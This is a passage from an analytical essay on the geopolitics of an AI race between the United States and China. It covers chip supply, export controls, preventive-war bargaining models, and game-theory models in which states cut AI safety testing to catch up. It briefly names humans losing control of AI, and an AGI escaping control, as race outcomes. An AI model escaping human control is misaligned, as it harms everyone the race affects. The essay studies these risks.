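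Domestic chips are safer to rely on but perform worse. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei, according to figures Chan cites. Before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90 percent. American export controls account for part of the change, so it does not prove that Chinese chips are now as good as Nvidia's. In 2026 Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest chips, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000. Chan still expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up for this by linking many chips into one large system, which needs more electricity for the same work.

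China can supply the electricity that AI needs. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has built as much capacity as the entire American grid has. About 80 percent of the 2025 total was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than their capacity suggests. Even so, Chinese AI companies have less reason to worry about power for new data centres than American ones, which warn that they are running short.

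The harder problem is making advanced chips in quantity. The Dutch company ASML makes the most precise chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but China cannot buy them. Chinese factories use older machines that have to pattern a layer several times, which spoils more chips and makes the good ones more expensive. According to a Nikkei report that Chan cites, these factories aim to increase output from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

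### China's several races

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats efficiency, adoption and physical machines as separate races. To save computing power, Chinese companies build models that use only part of the network for each word, and they store the weights at lower precision. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight but half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version can run on far fewer chips. Some research has found that very low precision makes a model worse.

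Open models have helped adoption, and The Cipher Brief puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. But free models don't earn much by themselves. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the companies' plans for turning downloads into a business and calls their long-term prospects uncertain. Chan notes that American companies make far more money directly from their models. In Sytsma's model, that income would pay for the leader's next round of hardware.

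Armed forces gain from AI only once they can use it. According to the Cipher Brief article, the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, whereas the Chinese government reviews models before release so that officials can use them sooner. A Chinese unit could therefore have a newer model than its American counterpart, even though American laboratories are ahead.

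China's advantage is clearest in robotics. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data. *Two Loops* argues that data from factories and robots may compound into an advantage over closed American models. If it does, the feedback between use and improvement will favour China, even though it is behind at the frontier. The Chinese government supports the effort with data centres, vouchers for computing time and procurement mandates, according to American Affairs, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

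China may also run these races because it lacks the chips and capital for the main one, as Chan's testimony partly suggests. An Egypt Independent report attributes the turn to open models partly to the same shortage. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025.

The chip shortage cannot fully explain China's interest in adoption, which is older. China's 2017 national plan already aimed to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government, five years before Washington's broad controls on AI chips. After the United States relaxed its limits on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. It would have bought all the chips it could get if it had expected the next year to be decisive.

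With a much larger supply of chips, China might stay in second place at the frontier and run more AI in its factories if its leaders prefer adoption. If only the chip shortage is holding them back, they would start competing for first place. China's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that its leaders prefer adoption, but they are a single decision, and Beijing may have wanted its own chip industry to be ready before it tried for the lead.

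### How export controls enter the calculation

In October 2022 and again in 2023, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, targeting the area where China is weakest. Chan thinks these export controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run. The controls also make stolen models less useful.

But a trailing government will also treat the controls as evidence of what the leader wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a state racing to AGI has two priorities, to avoid slowing its own development and to slow its competitors'. Chip controls fit the second. They also fit the narrower purpose of keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons, which Chan supports, but an official in Beijing cannot easily tell which purpose is behind them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy,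 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the aim is to keep China behind.

Chan says the controls shocked China's party-state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. One conclusion of Brookings' June 2026 discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, is that Chinese policymakers have good reason to commit further to their own supply chain.

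Whether export controls help the leader depends on when the decisive period comes. Suppose they halve the computing power China can get for the next five years, but lead it to build a full chip industry three years earlier than it otherwise would. The controls will have helped the United States if AGI arrives in two years, but may have helped China if it arrives in ten. A Chinese government that expects AGI soon will find the controls most threatening, because it won't expect to have its own chip industry in time.

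### Catching up and the case for war

The easier it is for a trailing state to catch up, the less it gains by attacking. Suppose the state would lose 100 by permanently coming second and 40 by fighting a war to prevent this. If it has an 80 percent chance of catching up without war, its expected loss from waiting is 20, so it should wait. If the chance falls to 30 percent, the expected loss rises to 70 and war looks better, provided the attack is sure to work.

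*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, predicts the second situation. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development and that AI takes over the main bottlenecks of AI research. From then on, everything else, including military power, depends on how good a state's best AI is at improving AI. The state with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. The race then ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates all others, humans lose control of AI, or a trailing superpower attacks while it still can.

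According to the paper, an attack is likely if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its programme, because the trailing state can then see that it is going to lose. This conflicts with Kreps's hope that openness would calm rivals, since openness would alarm a trailing state that was losing ground and reassure only one that was keeping pace.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a lead can only grow. Sytsma finds that leads fade under some conditions, but also that an intelligence explosion is hard to counter once it has begun. A follower that obtained the AI system doing the leader's research, by theft or otherwise, could speed up too. But governments may act before anyone knows whether a lead would grow or fade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off an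 intense security dilemma and an arms race.

Good security at the leader's laboratories can make a trailing state more likely to attack. Suppose the trailing state has an 80 percent chance of catching up, mostly through theft and distillation, and the leader then secures its model weights and blocks the fraudulent accounts used for distillation. If the chance drops to 30 percent, a rival that would have waited might attack instead.

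Poor security is also dangerous, because criminals and terrorists could steal models too, and a leader that expects to lose its work within months has too little time to test carefully. A leader with secure laboratories could slow down without being overtaken, and a rival that saw it slow down might be reassured. The danger is greatest if the leader secures its laboratories, tightens its chip controls and keeps racing, because the trailing state then loses several ways of catching up at once. Selling the trailing state access to finished models would let it share in the gains, although it could also distil those models.

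### States too far behind to follow

Most states cannot stay close to the leader on their own, but they can download open models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months. According to the Cipher Brief article, Chinese open models are fast becoming the standard base for national AI projects across the Global South. A country that uses them gets a good model for free, but it still has to find chips to run it on, and the Chinese companies could stop releasing new models.

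According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent, and to benefit at least as much from using AI as others do from inventing it. The article argues that they probably cannot become independent if building models continues to take huge amounts of energy, computing power and money.

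A weaker state could instead join a superpower's bloc. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes middle powers that commit fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this a "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty. If the chances of these were 60, 80, 80 and 70 percent, each given the ones before it, the wager would have about a 27 percent chance of success. The ally could do nothing if the superpower broke its word.

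Some middle powers control supplies that the leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips. Forethought advises such countries to take advantage of the United States needing them to beat China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* agrees that they could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but expects the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. Withholding supplies would probably speed this up, as American chip controls have in China. The best time to bargain is therefore early, while the threat is still credible and before anyone has carried it out.

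The Gulf states have cheap energy. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage, since it could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. It would give them less leverage over China, which is building power stations quickly.

European states and others could also pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project of "bridge powers" and cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members could share costs that none could meet alone. But Airbus took decades to rival Boeing, and a joint AI project would have to catch up with companies that release better models every few months.

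Russia has less to offer either bloc than the Netherlands or the Gulf states, but it has a large nuclear arsenal. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers whether a nuclear-armed state outside the race could use its weapons to deter dangerous AI development, and concludes that this deterrent would be very unreliable. Nobody can say exactly which step in AI development should trigger a nuclear response, and a state cannot carry out such a threat gradually. Russia would have to convince the United States that it would risk its own destruction over a training run whose importance neither government could judge.

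## Cutting safety to catch up

A state that cannot copy the leader fast enough can save time by doing less safety work on its own models. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months for each new model and spends four of them testing it and correcting dangerous behaviour. If the laboratory is three months behind, it can catch up on the next model by cutting this work to one month. This requires no extra chips or espionage, but it makes the laboratory more likely to release a system that it does not understand or cannot control.

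A state that rushes to develop a risky technology can endanger both its own people and other countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states for such technologies, reports that accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the American military rushed through new generations of aircraft in the Second World War. Some physicists building the atomic bomb worried, right up to the first test in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the work went ahead, partly for fear of a German bomb. A government that cuts its testing of AI likewise puts its rival at risk, along with countries that never joined the race.

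### A model of the trade

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner switches on its AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

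Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity has much the same role as the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' game.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so differences in capability usually decide the race when *μ* is large. When *μ* is close to 0, recklessness decides it, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

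Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, with the leader at 1.0, the trailing state at 0.6, and enmity at 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. The trailing state can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it lowers its safety level and overtakes the leader.

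The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its own safety to 0.5, where the trailing state no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the trailing state would then have to cut its safety to just below 0.1. Winning that way is worth about 0.1 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.2). In general, if the gap in capability is *Δ*, the trailing state stops gaining from overtaking when *s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, or at 1 if *Δ*/*e* exceeds 1.

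| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how many points of capability a real laboratory would gain by skipping its tests. In these results, the trailing state never wins, but it makes the race more dangerous because it is close enough to threaten the leader, which responds by taking risks. Adding more teams increases the danger because the top two tend to be closer in capability.

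### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when the teams know less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, stays careful because it can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also cut safety. When skill counts for a lot, near ties are more common than pairs of weak teams, so public knowledge is the most dangerous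 case in the middle column. With less enmity and a smaller role for skill, as in the last column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers knew almost nothing about where they stood, because nobody could say how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Published test scores have since given governments at least a rough idea of where they stand.

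In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow a state that is behind to win by luck. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, that probability is 50 percent if *m* is 0, 62 percent if *m* is 5 and 88 percent if *m* is 20.

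States cut safety to gain a lead, so they cut less when a lead is worth less. When their positions are public, states that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut precautions, while states that discover they are close cut them sharply. In a simulated race with high enmity, publicity is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Research often becomes more predictable as it nears its goal, so the openness Kreps recommends might calm two governments early in a race but alarm them near the end.

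A government's belief about *m* matters more than the true value of *m*. If officials wrongly think that progress follows reliably from effort, they will give up safety for an advantage that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid AI progress could have this effect. Their reasoning still holds, but their example is dated because they wrote in 2023, when they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away.

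A state can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of a state taking more risk because it thinks it is behind. The case does show a mistaken belief speeding up a weapons programme, but the number of missiles doesn't measure how carefully either country built them.

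Both models assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. In AI, a trailing state's experiments could also cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' choices. In the earlier example, the leader's safety was 0.5, and the same formulas give 0.1 for the trailing state. If the trailing state's choice counts for 40 percent of the total, overall safety falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Both states would then take even fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

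### When the trailing state gambles

Armstrong and colleagues imply that when two states know each other's capabilities, a narrower gap between them always means more danger. Stafford and colleagues find that a narrower gap can mean less danger. In their model, two states gradually move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level can deploy without risk. Unlike in the earlier models, a trailing state therefore has a reason to wait, because it might catch up safely.

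Whether it does wait depends on its enmity towards the leader and on how likely its inferior technology is to work. The calculation is easiest to follow if waiting means certain defeat by a leader whose system is safe. Defeat is worth 1 − *e*. A gamble that succeeds raises this to 1, a gain of *e*, and a gamble that ends in disaster lowers it to 0, a loss of 1 − *e*. The gamble pays if

(chance of winning) × *e* > (chance of disaster) × (1 − *e*).

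Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the trailing state needs better than a 40 percent chance of winning before it will cut safety. At an enmity of 0.5 it needs a 10 percent chance, and at 0.9 little more than 1 percent. A chance of catching up without cutting safety would raise these figures, and the danger that the leader will cause a disaster would lower them.

A hostile trailing state with a workable system may therefore deploy it despite the risk while behind, then become more careful once it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In that case, the race becomes safer as the gap closes. If the state is only moderately hostile, or its system is too weak to have much chance of success, it deploys and takes risks only once it catches up, which makes the race more dangerous.

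The two models give different results because a trailing state can still win in only one of them. China's AI models are six or seven months behind and widely used, so China looks more like a capable trailing state than a hopeless one. It is less clear that Beijing would see an American victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also consider only the least dangerous equilibrium in each situation, so a real race could be more dangerous than their results suggest.

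They also find that safer technology does not always make a race safer. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and both states always deploy their most capable version if each deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state waits until it catches up. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits as well, and if the two draw level they deploy only the weaker, better-understood version. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to use technology they had been avoiding. Below 17 percent, both already deploy their most capable version, so any further improvement makes the race safer.

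Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already using their riskiest technology. Lower enmity never increases the danger in this model.

### When a trailing state gives up

Economists have studied a similar question about companies competing for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with experience. A firm that does the research alone can expect a profit, but if both firms continue to the end, both can expect a loss.

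The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it will not leave, and the follower will have to. The follower foresees this and drops out at the start. Any head start, however small, produces this result, even if the follower is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery first.

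The follower stays in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, which means becoming the favourite to win and not just winning by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Research may go through stages, and the follower may finish an early stage first. Or the leader may learn of the follower's progress too late to respond. In AI, a new training method might put a follower ahead, and a secret project might do so before the leader noticed.

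Later work reaches similar results. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A leader in that position would have no reason to rush its testing. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds uncertainty about the technology. In its model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. People seem to behave in roughly this way. When Kassab and Xie (2025) had volunteers run patent races in a laboratory, players who were level made the most effort and followers made the least, with leaders in between.

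A state that fears what the winner will do to it may stay in a race that these results suggest it would abandon as hopeless. A company that leaves a patent race loses nothing more. Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying in the race costs 30 and the follower has a 20 percent chance of winning. A company's expected winnings are 20, which is less than the cost of staying, so it leaves. A state that would also lose 100 if its rival won is 200 better off winning than losing. A 20 percent chance of that is worth 40, which is more than the cost, so it stays.

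The patent models also don't include disasters. Effort in these models means spending, but a state could spend heavily on AI without neglecting safety, or neglect safety to save money.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

It seems natural that a bad enough disaster would make any state hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it would not. Two states are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. Its value is *V*, the chance that it is safe is *π*, a catastrophe costs each state *D*, and deploying costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

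Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, because an AGI that escapes control harms both states regardless of which one built it. The term cancels out when a state compares the payoffs, so deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, let *V* be 100, *π* 80 percent, *D* 1,000 and *I* 10. The payoff is −130 for deploying first and −200 for coming second, so each state wants to be first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, which would give each a payoff of 0.

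The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which a state deploys despite expecting a loss. In this example, the region runs from a *V* of 12.5 to 262.5. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe leaves the lower limit unchanged but raises the upper one to 512.5, so states deploy against their own interests over a wider range of values when a catastrophe would be worse.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits, so that waiting prevents nothing. If the rival would deploy only with probability *p*, waiting has an expected payoff of −200*p*, which is better than −130 when *p* is below 65 percent. If *D* is 10,000, waiting is better for any *p* below 96.5 percent, so even a small chance that the rival will hold back makes a severe catastrophe a strong reason to wait. RAND's prisoner's dilemma has a more hopeful result largely because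 its players can still choose not to race. The suicide-region paper argues instead that the race has already begun and that each side must assume the other will continue.

The paper also assumes that AGI is equally safe whoever deploys it, which is false if a trailing state overtakes the leader by cutting safety tests. Suppose the trailing state's system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and the leader's has an 80 percent chance. The trailing state's expected payoff is then −240 if it deploys first and −200 if it waits, so it should wait. The worse the catastrophe, the stronger the case for waiting. The cancellation is therefore more convincing for two evenly matched states than for a trailing state that can win only by being careless.

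A state that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, however, has an extra reason to deploy first, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". If the state in the example believes it is 5 percentage points safer, the premium is 50, and it grows with *D*. Two rival governments could each believe that their own AGI is safer. By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take as much care or more when a disaster would harm them more, because in their model each state's own precautions change the odds of a disaster.

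The suicide-region paper argues that a limited accident is unlikely to slow the race, because it would mainly raise estimates of *D*. But an accident might also lower estimates of *π*, and a fall from 80 to 40 percent would double the value at which states begin to deploy, from 12.5 to 25.

Inspections would help while both states were far from AGI, but a trailing state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper's remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received 40 percent of *V*, states would begin to deploy at 62.5 instead of 12.5, and with equal shares neither would gain by being first.

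### How laboratories and states have behaved

To test these models, an outsider would have to compare the precautions that leading and trailing developers take with equally capable systems. Much of that safety work happens inside companies, and a developer may test less only because it has less money or fewer chips.

The suicide-region paper, revised in May 2026, mostly uses examples from 2024. In May of that year, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, after both its leaders resigned. OpenAI was then at or near the front, so the episode is not evidence about companies that are behind. If competition was the cause, it fits the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues that a leader with a close rival will cut its precautions.

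The paper also finds something like the saviour premium in what company leaders say. Elon Musk presented xAI, which entered the race late, as a correction to the faults of OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Both men also have commercial reasons to describe their companies as the responsible ones.

Chinese companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 does not clearly show whether they cut safety to catch up. Some release their best models openly, and a developer cannot withdraw an open model once other people have downloaded it. In that respect they take fewer precautions than American companies that keep their best models closed, but they also have commercial reasons for openness. The distillation that Anthropic alleges would save time without reducing testing, although the copied abilities may come without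 the original model's safeguards.

The Chinese government's reviews of models before release, preference for AI adoption and limits on H200 imports all suggest that it is in no hurry to reach AGI first. This fits the patent models, in which a follower that cannot overtake saves its effort, but Chinese leaders would behave the same way if they did not believe that the race was decisive.

Amodei, whose company is among the leading AI developers, wants both slower development and a large lead for democracies. These goals are compatible in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Beijing would have to accept a wider gap in return for that extra care, and trust the leader to spend the time on safety.

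## Why a widening gap can reward an early attack

To accept a wider gap, Beijing would have to rely on a promise from the leading state. Even a sincere promise might be worth little, because nobody could hold the leading state to it once the gap had grown. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can push a state into a war it would rather not fight.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Such a settlement should always exist, because war destroys things that both sides value. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, expect a war to split it 60 to 40, and would each lose 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so both are better off with any division that gives the first between 50 and 70.

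Bargaining between two states can fail because they misjudge each other's strength or bluff about it. But it can also fail when both sides have all the facts. A state that is gaining strength will be able to demand a better division later. It can promise not to, but no court or police force will make it keep its word. The weakening state may therefore fight while its chances are still fair, even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in a few years.

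Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced the danger of an early attack to shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can keep the peace during a slow shift by making concessions along the way, but during a fast one it may have nothing to offer today that makes up for what the declining state is about to lose.

### The condition for peace

In a simplified version of these models, two states divide a prize worth 1 each year. The trailing state values a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff this year, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) to it today. If it fights a war, it suffers a one-time loss of *c*, and the winner takes the entire prize from then on. Its chance of winning is *p*₁ if it fights this year and *p*₂ if it fights next year, after the leader has pulled further ahead. Fighting this year is therefore worth *p*₁/(1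 − *d*) − *c*.

The most the leader can offer for peace this year is the whole prize, 1. Next year it will be stronger, and it will offer only what it takes to keep the trailing state from fighting then, which is *p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*. Peace therefore holds if

1 + *d*(*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*) ≥ *p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

The bracket on the left cannot fall below zero, because a state that would lose by fighting can simply decline to fight.

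An example shows how the condition can fail, though its numbers are not estimates of any real balance. Suppose *d* is 0.9, so that the prize is worth 10 in all, and the trailing state's chances of winning fall from 45 percent to 10 percent in one year. If *c* is 0.5, fighting now is worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. Fighting next year would be worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The trailing state therefore does better by fighting now, even if the leader offers all it can give this year. Fighting now stops being the better choice only when *c* exceeds 3.5, or 35 percent of the prize. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than that.

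The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the trailing state's chances fell to the same 10 percent over seven years, by five points a year, it could still expect 3.5 from fighting next year. Peace this year would then be worth up to 4.15, against 4 for war, so the leader could offer enough to prevent an attack, both now and at every later step. With these numbers, the leader can make up for a first-year fall of at most between six and seven points. A lead that widens steadily is therefore much less dangerous than one that AI research suddenly multiplies.

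A government would not be certain that a shift was coming. If the balance stayed at 45 percent, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Waiting therefore gains the trailing state 0.6 if no shift comes and loses it 2.55 if one does. At *c* = 0.5, war pays if the state thinks a shift has more than about a 19 percent chance of happening. Costlier wars need stronger suspicions:

| Cost of war, *c* | Value of fighting now | Most that peace is worth if the shift is certain | War pays if the chance of a shift exceeds |
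|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.45 | 19% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | never |

The 45 percent is a high estimate of the attacker's chance of winning. "Winning" here means ending the leader's AI programme as a threat, and a state that cannot reach most of the leader's data centres may have far less than an even chance of doing so. If *p*₁ is below about 20 percent, the trailing state should wait even if war would do it little harm and the shift is certain.

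The model also assumes that an attack permanently fixes the balance of power. An attack on an AI programme would more likely delay it, because its researchers would still know how to rebuild what they had lost. Suppose instead that the winner keeps the prize for a few years, after which the leader becomes as strong as it would have been anyway and the trailing state is left with the same 0.5. At *c* = 0.5, a war that delays the leader by four years is worth about 1.4, slightly less than peace, while one that delays it by five years is worth about 1.6, slightly more. Bombing a data centre might set a leader back by months, which on these numbers would not justify even a war with a low *c*.

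### What the trailing state cannot see

Fearon and Powell treat a shift in power as something that simply happens, as when one country's economy grows faster than another's. But a government can choose whether to back a crash programme. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask what changes when the shift comes from such a choice.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, if the rival can see the investment, the threat of war deters the first state from making it, so neither the shift in power nor the war happens. If the rival cannot see it, the first state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the first state is building anything. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was launched partly over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned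 out not to have.

Under the 19 percent threshold, a government may attack even after its spies find nothing. Suppose it initially sees a 30 percent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and its spies would detect a real one 60 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 15 percent, which is below the threshold, and the government waits. If they would detect a programme only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 23 percent, and the government attacks, even though there is a 77 percent chance that the rival has no programme.

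Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against rivals that are not arming. A state that can attack effectively and with little loss to itself can act on a slight suspicion, which is often wrong. Better means of attacking an AI programme could therefore make mistaken attacks more common.

American laboratories are openly trying to build AGI, but they can hide how close they are. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study a similar problem in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), in which one state works on nuclear weapons and another tracks its progress with imperfect information. The watching state can tolerate a programme that seems far from success and has more reason to attack one that seems close. Because its estimate can be wrong, it may attack a programme that is still years from success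 or wait until the other state already has a weapon.

These results bear on whether openness calms a rival, a question on which Kreps disagrees with Amadori and colleagues. In Debs and Monteiro's model, visibility prevents war because the state that would have built the weapon decides not to. American companies are building advanced AI in plain sight, and no Chinese threat has stopped them, so openness is not having that effect.

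### War to prevent a monopoly, and war to keep one

Burdette and Demelash draw on this literature in the most direct study of whether AGI could lead to preventive war. They set aside technical forecasts and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. They build a framework of the variables that shape the pressure to attack, apply it to AGI, and use three scenarios to examine how that pressure might lead to war. From these, they conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks, which include strikes short of war.

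A trailing state that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast and fight a stronger opponent. A leader that already has AGI knows the technology works and can use it in the war. In the model, suppose such a leader has an 80 percent chance of winning now and expects a 50 percent chance once its rival also has AGI. With everything else as before, attacking now is worthwhile until *c* exceeds 7, twice the limit for the trailing state. The numbers are again invented, but a strong state trying to keep its lead will often accept greater losses from war than a weak state that has little to protect.

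Bas and Coe's earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), finds that when one state already has a new military technology, war is more likely if the technology's spread would cause a large, likely and durable shift in power. A leader whose AI kept improving might expect to stay ahead even after its rival reached AGI. It would then have less reason to attack, because it would lose little by letting the rival get there.

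The finding about monopolies should also worry the trailing state, because it weakens the main reason for waiting. The condition for peace assumes that a state can always decline to fight, but the trailing state loses that choice if the leader attacks. At *c* = 4 the trailing state would normally keep the peace, which is worth 1 to it, while fighting now is worth only 0.5. If it were sure that the leader would attack next year, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 4) = −1.7, and it would do better to fight now. A leader can reduce this danger by convincing its rival that it will allow a second AGI to exist, though talk of keeping a lead "as large as possible" makes that harder.

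Leaders' beliefs about AI also affect the incentive to attack early. Discussing the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It describes an awkward choice for people who advise governments. They can explain how much AI might change the world, which may give leaders a reason to attack, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Import AI suggests that most people would find keeping leaders uninformed the less attractive option, but it leaves the question open.

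Silence would probably not work for long, since company executives already describe their plans to governments and the public. It would also leave leaders ignorant of the risk of losing control of AI, which is the best reason either side has to slow down.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* concludes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is. Both responses are consistent with the table above, where a government that expects a war to do it little harm will attack on a one-in-five chance that the threat is real, while one that expects a terrible war will wait until it is nearly certain.

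### Why a government might hesitate, and why it might not

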